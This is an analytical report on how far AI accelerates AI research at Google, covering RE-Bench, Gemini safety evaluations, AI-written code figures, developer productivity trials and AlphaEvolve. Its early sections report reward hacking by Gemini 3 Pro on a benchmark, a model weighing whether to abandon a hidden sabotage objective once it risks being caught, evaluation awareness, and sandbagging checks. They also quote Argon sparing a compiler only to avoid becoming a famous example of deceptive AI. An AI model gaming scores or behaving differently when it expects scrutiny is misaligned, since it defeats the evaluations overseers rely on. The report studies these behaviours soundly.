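RE-Bench could overstate models' research ability. Anyone can download it, so a model's training data may include discussions of its tasks. A model can also do well by recalling published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Restricted Architecture MLM in one attempt by borrowing from MLP-Mixer, an existing design that largely avoids the forbidden operations. Google called this a non-trivial insight and commented that "creativity is substituted by knowledge". Plenty of good human research also borrows from existing work, so this is only a partial objection.

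Models may also try to raise their scores without doing better work. In one RE-Bench transcript, Gemini 3 Pro used its remaining time to check its score again and "perhaps get a lucky low validation loss", meaning a low error due to chance. Google DeepMind listed this as an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits how it is scored instead of doing the task properly. Taking the best of 16 runs makes this kind of luck matter more.

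Other features could make models look less capable, which matters more for safety. For its hacking tests, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts than most earlier models had, more time and new tools, explaining that measuring the newest model accurately was more important than keeping results comparable. For RE-Bench, it kept METR's scaffold and the 32-hour budget it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes the scores easier to compare, but a model might do better with tools built for it. Google's own researchers can adapt their tools to each new model, so they may be getting more out of Gemini than the benchmark suggests.

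### Were the models doing their best?

A model could also score badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging on Gemini 3 Pro, and staff read transcripts from the research and misalignment tests. They found several in which the model clearly identified its environment as artificial, but none in which it deliberately underperformed.

In one transcript from a stealth challenge, the model had already triggered two warnings and would be stopped if it triggered another. It considered whether to "sandbag", by which it meant giving up its hidden objective and finishing its ordinary work, but decided to keep going. Abandoning a risky plan is different from concealing what it could do, but the transcript shows that the model could weigh up the consequences of being caught and change its behaviour to suit.

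These checks depend largely on reading the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind found that 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts were comprehensible and 99.85 per cent were informative about the model's answer. That makes it more likely that staff would have seen a plan to underperform. Readable reasoning gives less protection against a model that underperforms without writing down why, and the company found at least one sign during training that Gemini 3 Pro suspected it was being tested.

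### The newer assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

By October 2026, Google had moved beyond a single benchmark for research ability. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro. It includes a broader assessment of AI research, a section on elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance), and one on independent external testing. The weapons assessment also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance separately.

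The new approach suits the acceleration level better because it assesses whether AI has sped up research from start to finish, which is close to the level's definition. However, it relies on a judgement about how Google works, so it is harder to reproduce than a benchmark. Outsiders with enough computing power can check Google's RE-Bench score by running the benchmark on a public model, but they can't repeat an assessment of the company's research.

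thezvi welcomed the length of the Argon report but often could not tell what its scores meant. He also objected that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always won. He gave sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, as the clearest example. According to thezvi, the summary of the frontier safety assessment could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds, and the framework calls for precautionary safeguards when a threshold cannot be ruled out.

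He also quotes Argon deciding not to hijack a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. Tampering with a compiler would be a very effective form of code sabotage because it could put a hidden flaw into everything engineers build with it. Argon's stated reason was that it would otherwise "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This is one line from one model, and the model did make the right choice. But a test of whether a model will commit sabotage is useful only if the model would make the same choice when it did not expect anyone to write about it.

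## How much does AI already speed up research and engineering at Google?

Google DeepMind concluded in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. Six months earlier, Google's chief executive had said that AI was generating three quarters of the company's new code. Both can be true, because writing code is only one part of research and much of Google's code has nothing to do with training models.

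The most careful measurements from inside Google are also the oldest and come from a controlled trial in the summer of 2024, when its engineers used AI mainly to finish lines of code and make small edits. By 2026 they were handing whole tasks to agents, but the published figures on this come mostly from executives and product announcements, with little or no explanation of how they were measured. Acceleration level 1 depends on how much a model has sped up AI progress, so outsiders trying to judge whether a model has reached it have good evidence only about the older tools.

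### What counts as AI-written code

The latest figure comes from Sundar Pichai (2026), who said in *Cloud Next ‘26* on 22 April that 75 per cent of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. On an earnings call in October 2024, he had put the share at more than a quarter (Fortune, 2024). Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gives about 30 per cent for April 2025.

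Pichai's post does not explain how Google calculates the share. Google's engineers have published definitions for a narrower measure that covers only code completion, which suggests how to continue a line as someone types. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) defines the share as the characters that engineers accept from AI suggestions, divided by those characters plus the ones they type by hand, with pasted text excluded. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) adds most pasted text to the total, which sharply lowers the share.

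| Date | AI's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6% | Code completion |
| June 2024 | 50% | Code completion, ignoring pasted text |
| October 2024 | Over 25% | "New code", as stated by Pichai |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | Code completion, counting most pasted text |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | Code completion, ignoring pasted text |
| April 2025 | About 30% | "New code", as stated by Pichai |
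| Autumn 2025 | 50% | "New code", as stated by Pichai |
| April 2026 | 75% | "New code", as stated by Pichai |

The two figures for March 2025 cover the same four weeks of work. Together they imply that, of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. The AI share is therefore about 71 per cent if pasted text is excluded and 29 per cent if it is included.

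Pichai's "about 30 per cent" in April 2025 is close to the lower figure, so his series may count pasted text, though this is a guess. If it does, and Google still counted the same way in 2026, AI could have reached 75 per cent only by taking over much of the copying that engineers used to do themselves. This is plausible, because an agent that moves a function from one file to another generates the whole change. But some of the rise since 2025 would then come from counting copying as AI-generated, even though copying was already quick.

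AI's share of code also doesn't measure how much faster a team works. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week, and AI now writes 75 per cent of its code. The team's output has not changed if AI writes 750 lines and the engineers write 250, but it has quadrupled if the engineers still write 1,000 lines and agents add 3,000.

Staff may have reasons to use AI other than its usefulness. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the company has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. Some of the help may also come from models other than Gemini. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind staff may use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Google's framework assesses Google's own models, so a speed-up from Claude would not put a Gemini model at acceleration level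 1, even though the laboratory would gain just as much speed.

### Pichai's claims about speed

In the same post, Pichai said that agents and engineers working together had completed a particularly complex code migration (moving existing software to a new language, library or system) six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year earlier. He also said a team had used Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, to get from an idea to a prototype of the Gemini app for Mac computers in a few days. He described engineers "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces", but this doesn't show how much more they get done.

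The sixfold figure is the most specific but hard to generalise from. Pichai chose one project from the many that Google must have finished that year. Migrations also suit AI unusually well, since the old software shows what the new version should do and engineers can test one against the other. Pichai doesn't say whether anyone measured the earlier pace on a similar project or estimated it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes such timings as "pretty impossible to fact-check".

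Pichai wrote the post for Google Cloud's annual conference, where the company sells AI tools to other businesses, and he presented these examples as proof that Google is its own first customer. The examples may be accurate, but Google had a strong incentive to pick its best results and leave out any migration that the agents botched.

### The controlled trial

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 96 full-time Google software engineers in June and July 2024 and randomly assigned 48 to use AI features and 48 to switch them off. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups cannot be explained by keener or better engineers choosing to use AI.

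Everyone built the same service, which recorded messages from a fictional product. They started from ten files and 474 lines of code they had not seen before, and finished when all the tests passed. The AI group had three features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and turned written instructions into code.

Ninety-three people completed the task. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, about 16 per cent less than the 114 minutes taken by those without. A statistical test on the logarithm of the times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people, gave a p-value of 0.038. This means that if the tools had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have appeared by chance in about 4 per cent of such trials.

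The result became less certain when Paradis and colleagues adjusted for differences between the engineers. By chance, 44 per cent of the AI group usually coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28 per cent of the control group, and engineers who coded that much were faster on the task. After adjusting for this and other traits, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 40 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, so the adjusted result was not statistically significant.

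A saving of about a fifth is therefore most likely, but the trial's results are also consistent with a much larger saving or none. The trial measured only the time spent in the editor and related coding tools on one task designed to take under three hours. It did not measure how long a colleague would need to review the code, or whether the code would cause problems later. Paradis and colleagues acknowledged the risk of bias in testing their own team's tools, and warned that the effect might not hold for other tools or at later dates.

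That warning matters more now because none of the 96 engineers had an agent that could work on a problem for hours. The trial probably understates how much AI helps a Google engineer in 2026, though nobody can work out by how much from the trial alone.

### A study of everyday work

Tabachnyk and colleagues studied a larger group of developers doing their ordinary jobs. They looked at Transform Code, a feature that lets an engineer select code and describe a small edit in plain words, such as "add tests". They compared about 36,000 developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who had not started by December.

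Tabachnyk and colleagues used difference-in-differences. For example, if adopters go from 10 finished changes a month to 13 while non-adopters go from 10 to 11 over the same period, the tool's estimated effect is two extra changes a month, assuming adopters would also have reached 11 without it. They also adjusted for each developer's role, seniority, region and type of work.

Adopters submitted 17.5 per cent more changes a month, with a confidence interval from 15.9 to 19.0 per cent. The huge sample makes the interval narrow but does not remove bias. An engineer who has just finished planning a project and is about to write a lot of code has a good reason to try a new coding tool that month, and would have submitted more changes anyway. Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found no significant difference between the groups before adoption, which is evidence against long-standing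 differences but weaker evidence against a change in someone's work that coincides with adoption.

Tabachnyk and colleagues also found that active coding time per change, adjusted for the size of the change, did not fall significantly, which makes this worry more serious. If people submitted 17.5 per cent more changes and each took as long as before, they must have spent more time coding, unless the changes had become smaller. Some of that time may have come from looking things up, since the sessions in which developers left the editor to do so became 3.6 per cent shorter. But a busy phase of coding would produce the same pattern. The effect was also largest in the first two months and smaller afterwards, which they attribute to the novelty of the tool.

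The study is still useful evidence that the gains in the trial extend beyond an artificial exercise. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because it covered software developers across Google and did not separate out the people who build models. Earlier tools seem to have helped less. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported a 6 per cent cut in the time taken for each round of coding among more than 10,000 developers.

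### Where the saved time goes

Faster writing can create more work for other people. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed 1,110 comments that Google software engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025 about how AI had changed their work over the previous three months. For every kind of task, including debugging and documentation, engineers described working faster but also complained about the time it took to check AI output.

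One engineer reported spending less time writing code and more time "babysitting the AI". Others pointed out that a colleague can now produce a very large code change in minutes, but the reviewer still has to read every line. Baolin and Harvey also found that prototypes took almost no time to build, but that handling unusual cases and connecting to internal systems at the end could take more effort than building the whole thing by hand. Pichai's example of the Mac app covered only the work up to the prototype.

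Comments like these cannot show how common a problem is, or whether the checking cancels out the time saved. Earlier questions may also have prompted people to think about code generation, as Baolin and Harvey note. But the comments are a reason to distrust any measure that stops when the code is written, including the share of AI-written code and, to a lesser extent, the controlled trial.

The extra checking is worth having for safety because Google's reviewers are one of its main defences against sabotage by a model that writes code. A company could easily speed up by reviewing code less carefully, and at Google the shorter review time would look like a productivity gain in most of these statistics.

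### How AlphaEvolve works

Google's clearest examples of AI improving the machinery of AI development come from AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and gives it a score.
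2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with other versions and their scores.
3. A Gemini model reads the prompt and proposes a specific edit.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. Weak candidates can fail on small, cheap tests before they reach expensive ones.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

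The first version combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many quick suggestions, with the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. The program runs each time, so a bad idea gets a low score and does little harm, even if the model proposed it confidently.

AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, which Novikov and colleagues call its main limitation. Before the search begins, an engineer has to decide which problem is worth solving and how to measure success. RE-Bench had a similar limitation, but AlphaEvolve's results went into Google's production systems.

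### What AlphaEvolve has improved

| Area | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre scheduling | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Simulation, then measurement across the data centres after deployment |
| Gemini training | One routine 23% faster; total training time 1% shorter | Run times on Google's own chips, with half the test inputs held back |
| Chip design | Unnecessary bits removed from one circuit | Verification, then approval by the chip's designers |
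| Running models on graphics chips | One routine 32% faster | Tests on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts |

The scheduling gain comes from a formula a few lines long. Google's data centres assign jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors. AlphaEvolve's formula ranks the available machines for each job so that less capacity is wasted. The 0.7 per cent is an average over all of Google's computing, including Search and YouTube. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that the formula had already been in use for over a year. This is probably the best established gain in this section, since Google tested the formula on recent data not used in the search and then measured the effect again in real use.

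The 23 per cent speedup that people tend to quote from the training result applies to one routine for multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers used in most of a model's calculations. If 23 per cent faster means that the routine does 1.23 times as much work in the same time, it takes about 19 per cent less time. This shortened the whole training run by only 1 per cent, so the routine must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of the run. Saving 1 per cent is still worth a lot of money when a run is expensive, but it is a small acceleration.

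AlphaEvolve also saved staff time on this job. Novikov and colleagues say it replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments, while the announcement, published the same month, says it replaced weeks of engineering. Either would be a large saving for the few specialists who do this work, but the discrepancy suggests that nobody had timed it closely.

The chip result is the weakest. AlphaEvolve found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips (TPUs), and Google included the change in a forthcoming design. Novikov and colleagues report that the software Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the chip would presumably have ended up much the same without AlphaEvolve.

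In May 2025, the AlphaEvolve paper described the overall gains as moderate and said that improvements took months to feed through into the next version of AlphaEvolve. Even so, a Gemini model was already improving the training of later Gemini models, which is the feedback loop that worries Google DeepMind in its account of runaway progress.

Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes much wider use. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to optimise the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Spanner, one of Google's main databases, writes to storage, and suggested ways to reduce the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 per cent.

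These are real engineering gains, but they provide little evidence of how fast Google improves its models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and it mixes Google's internal results with testimonials from customers, such as the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its models. Google Cloud now markets AlphaEvolve to businesses and still cites the 23 per cent and 1 per cent figures from 2025.

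### From engineering to research

Google's leaders have begun to talk about AI helping to build AI. In the May 2026 update, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into its next TPUs. He called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". He may have meant the 2025 simplification or a later, more impressive one, but he gave no measurement that would show which.

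The most informative account of AI doing machine learning research is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which researchers describe using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They gave it a simple script for a basic probe and let it look for designs with fewer errors. AlphaEvolve independently found designs resembling MultiMax, which also appears in the paper.

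AlphaEvolve automated the search for a better probe design, but the researchers still had to set up the problem, run a small search, and check the results on measures that AlphaEvolve had not been optimising, to make sure that a better score meant a better probe. When results on those measures lagged behind, they had to find out why, then run a larger search and fix the computing bottlenecks it caused. Surprising failures were common.

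This fits the partial automation Google DeepMind found when it assessed Argon. The probe work was safety research, which automation level 1 excludes, but a team using the same method to improve Gemini's abilities would come close to a high-risk internal use.

The precautions Novikov and colleagues took would be useful in a safety case for such work. The scheduling formula is short enough to read, and it can only rank machines that Google's existing system has already approved for the job. Engineers can check whether a rewritten circuit does exactly what the old one did. Similar assurances would be far harder to give about an agent that chose its own experiments and interpreted the results.

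### An illustrative calculation

A large speed-up in coding can produce a much smaller speed-up in research. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, with 8 spent coding, 6 waiting for experiments to run, and 6 on planning, analysis and discussion. These numbers are invented, but 40 per cent is a plausible guess for the share of time spent coding. Only 36 per cent of the engineers in the controlled trial said they coded for five or more hours a day, and researchers may well code less than software engineers.

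If *p* is the share of the project spent on coding and *s* is how many times faster the coding becomes, the whole project becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

With the trial's best estimate, a 21 per cent saving, the 8 weeks of coding become 6.3 and the project takes 18.3 weeks, which is about 1.09 times as fast. With Pichai's sixfold figure, the coding takes 1.3 weeks and the project 13.3, which is 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still need 12 weeks.

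| Share of the project spent on coding | Coding takes 21% less time | Coding is six times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.04 times as fast | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.09 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.14 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Version 2.0 of the framework gave a doubling of AI progress as its example of a critical acceleration. Faster coding alone could double this project's speed only if coding took up more than half of the project. If reviewers spent two extra weeks checking the AI's code, the speedup would fall from 1.5 times to 1.3 times.

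The other stages would also have to speed up, and waiting for experiments is the hardest to shorten. If AI made the experiments run 1 per cent faster, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's training, the team would save about ten hours out of six weeks.

The calculation could be too pessimistic because it assumes that the team does the same project with the same experiments, only sooner. When code takes little effort to write, researchers may test ideas they would once have dismissed as too much trouble, or run several projects at once while agents work on each. They may also write better software for their experiments and so need fewer experiments. On the other hand, many teams already write code while they wait for results, so faster coding saves them less time than the formula gives.

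## How could anyone tell that AI progress has sped up?

No published measurement can yet show whether a model has reached acceleration level 1, because none shows both how much faster AI is improving and how much of that speedup the model caused. Controlled trials can isolate the effect of AI, but only on small pieces of work. Company logs and staff estimates cover real research, but neither reliably shows how long the work would have taken without AI. Trends in capability track the overall pace of progress but give little evidence of its cause.

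Much of the evidence is also private. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

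### Controlled trials

The ideal trial would give half of a laboratory's researchers a new model, keep the other half on the old one, and compare what each half achieved over several months. No AI company has published such a trial. The closest substitutes are trials of software developers, such as Google's from 2024 and two that METR ran later on open-source projects.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tools, and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet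 models. Because they described every task before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting one job into three could not make AI look more productive.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively.

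Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their own code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge of how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that the result may not hold for unfamiliar code or for later models.

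METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
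| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and the estimates of time saved probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one never finished a task randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

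The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, deliberately used assumptions that favour AI and estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent. That is far from a doubling, but the reanalysis relies on METR's data, which do not include the heaviest users of AI.

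Trials like these get harder as AI gets more useful. A company can get around this in a way METR can't, because it controls who gets a new model and when. Google could pick half its research teams at random to receive each new model a month before the others. The other teams would keep using the old model in the meantime, so nobody would have to give up AI. The comparison would still be rough, because there are few teams, they share code and ideas, and a month is a short time in research. It would also measure only what the new model adds to the old one, so Google would have to add up the gains from several releases to estimate the whole effect.

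### Logs of the work that AI does

Google's competitors have recently begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out. Anthropic publishes the R&D Automation Index, which rates its research tasks on a six-step scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At AL0, the bottom step, AI isn't involved. At AL3 it does large parts of a task under close direction, at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it needs no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work (AL4) as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

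The rise is steep, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If a researcher who used to direct an agent closely now checks its work at the end, the task moves from AL3 to AL4, even if it takes just as long. The index is therefore better suited to tracking Google's automation level than its acceleration level. Anthropic also built the index from internal records that outsiders cannot see, including Slack messages. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

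OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a day. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment counts as much as one that succeeds, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents did the work of three extra people for every employee. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

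OpenAI's data on success are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty, but over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged these outcomes, and OpenAI left out the cases where the classifier was uncertain, which probably include a lot of open-ended research, where success is hardest to define. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents.

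Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line was as useful and concise as before, researchers were more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

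METR's first trial gives a reason to doubt Kwa's assumption. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47 per cent more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish. Newer models may write more concise code, but a company would have to check this before treating eight times the code as evidence of close to eight times the work.

### Staff estimates

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy, and it covers the planning, analysis and discussion that trials and code counts leave out. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times their usual output with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, according to gentic.news. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about the same period, and they estimated gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

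METR asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. The two can differ widely, because someone with an agent may do many small jobs that were never worth doing before. These jobs would have taken days by hand, so the speed-up looks large, but the research may have advanced little.

The bigger problem is that people misjudge their own speed. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them about 25 per cent faster when it had made them about 16 per cent slower, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same proportion, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7 times. There is no reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but the example shows how far off an honest estimate can be.

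Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the report on automated research and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Google DeepMind's framework avoids that mistake with a separate level for acceleration.

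Google could make its staff estimates more useful by asking people to predict how long particular projects will take with and without AI, then timing the projects. The developers in METR's first trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest but misjudged the effect of AI. A company that kept comparing predictions with results could learn how much to correct for that error.

### Trends in efficiency and capability

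Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. One version tracks the cost of training a model to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a basic test of predicting text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cost fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

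This measure is close to what a laboratory's researchers produce, but it is hard to apply to the newest models. Analysts usually estimate how much models have improved, subtract the part explained by bigger training runs, and credit the rest to better methods. Any error in the estimate of computing power therefore affects the estimate of progress, and outsiders' estimates of computing power have been very uncertain since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of progress across all stages of training that range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. The rate also seems to depend on scale. One group they cite, considering only the first stage of training, found gains of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

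A capability index can be calculated without knowing how a company trained its model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so Epoch can compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch believes the index began to rise faster in early 2024. That was a year before Anthropic released Claude Code and more than a year before METR found developers working more slowly with AI, so AI assistants are unlikely to have caused much of the change. A company that treated any acceleration in the index as a sign that AI was speeding up research would have raised a false alarm in 2024.

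The measured speed-up also depends on when the faster period is taken to start. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which relies heavily on private benchmarks and is not comparable with Epoch's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives two of Anthropic's calculations. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Only the second calculation would meet a threshold of a twofold speed-up.

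The second figure is weaker because it rests on a gap of only two months between releases. Progress on an index comes in jumps because companies release models irregularly, and one very good model can look like a new trend until the next few come out. Todd concluded that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by a large amount.

### Separating AI from chips and staff

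AI companies are buying more chips and hiring more people as their models improve, and either could speed up progress without help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

Suppose a company's score on the Epoch index rises by 16 points one year and 20 the next. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that the score rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles, whether through bigger training runs or better methods. In the first year, the company quadruples its training compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute therefore grows 12 times, or about 3.6 doublings, which adds 16 points. To gain 20 points in the second year, the company needs a growth factor about 1.8 times as large as the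 first year's. The table shows three ways this could happen, assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that efficiency grows in step with research effort.

| What changed in the second year | Training compute | Staff and experiments | Research effort added by AI | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger training runs | 7.2 times | 3 times | None | 3 times |
| More staff and experiments | 4 times | 5.4 times | None | 5.4 times |
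| AI doing research | 4 times | 3 times | 1.8 times | 5.4 times |

The index rises by 20 points in every row, but only the last row describes a model that has sped up research. An outsider who knew how much computing power the company used for training could tell the first row from the others. To tell the second from the third, the outsider would also need to know how many researchers the company had and how much computing power it used for experiments. Companies rarely publish any of this. Without it, the factor of 1.8 that the outsider is looking for is smaller than the spread in estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 3.5 to 10.

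AI may also account for part of the first row. If customers pay more for a better model, the company can spend the money on chips and use them to build an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. Google's definition refers to a model "used to accelerate AI development", which presumably excludes a model that only earns the money for it, though the effect on the pace of progress could be the same.

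### Would a speed-up sustain itself?

A company could meet Google's definition with a single speedup in research. If a model doubled the pace of research and later models added no further speedup, progress would stay at the new pace. The runaway progress that Google DeepMind fears is more likely if each improvement in AI leads to a larger one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate when that would happen, holding staff and chips constant. A model that scores one point higher on the Epoch index makes research more productive by some percentage. The extra research improves algorithmic efficiency by about the same percentage, which raises the score again. They calculate that this second gain is also one point if the first made research 15 per cent more productive. Below 15 per cent, each round adds less than the one before and the process fades.

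They then estimate the actual percentage from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time nobody had firm evidence that AI sped up engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. One extra point would therefore lead to about 0.6 of a point in the next round and about 0.35 in the round after. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect seems to be getting stronger.

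Their conclusion is fragile, as they admit. The 9 per cent is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead improved tenfold, the highest estimate they cite, and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent average. However, they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If the gain were 2.7 times, the average would be about 6 per cent a point, below either threshold.

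### A version of the level that outsiders could check

Google could tell by fixing a baseline, a metric and a threshold. The baseline could be Google's average rate of algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2024, the period Google DeepMind named in version 2.0 of the framework. The metric could be the computing power Google needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Google could measure this better than any outsider by training some models with this year's methods and others with last year's, on the same chips and at several sizes. The threshold could be twice the baseline rate, provided that Google would not have reached that rate without AI.

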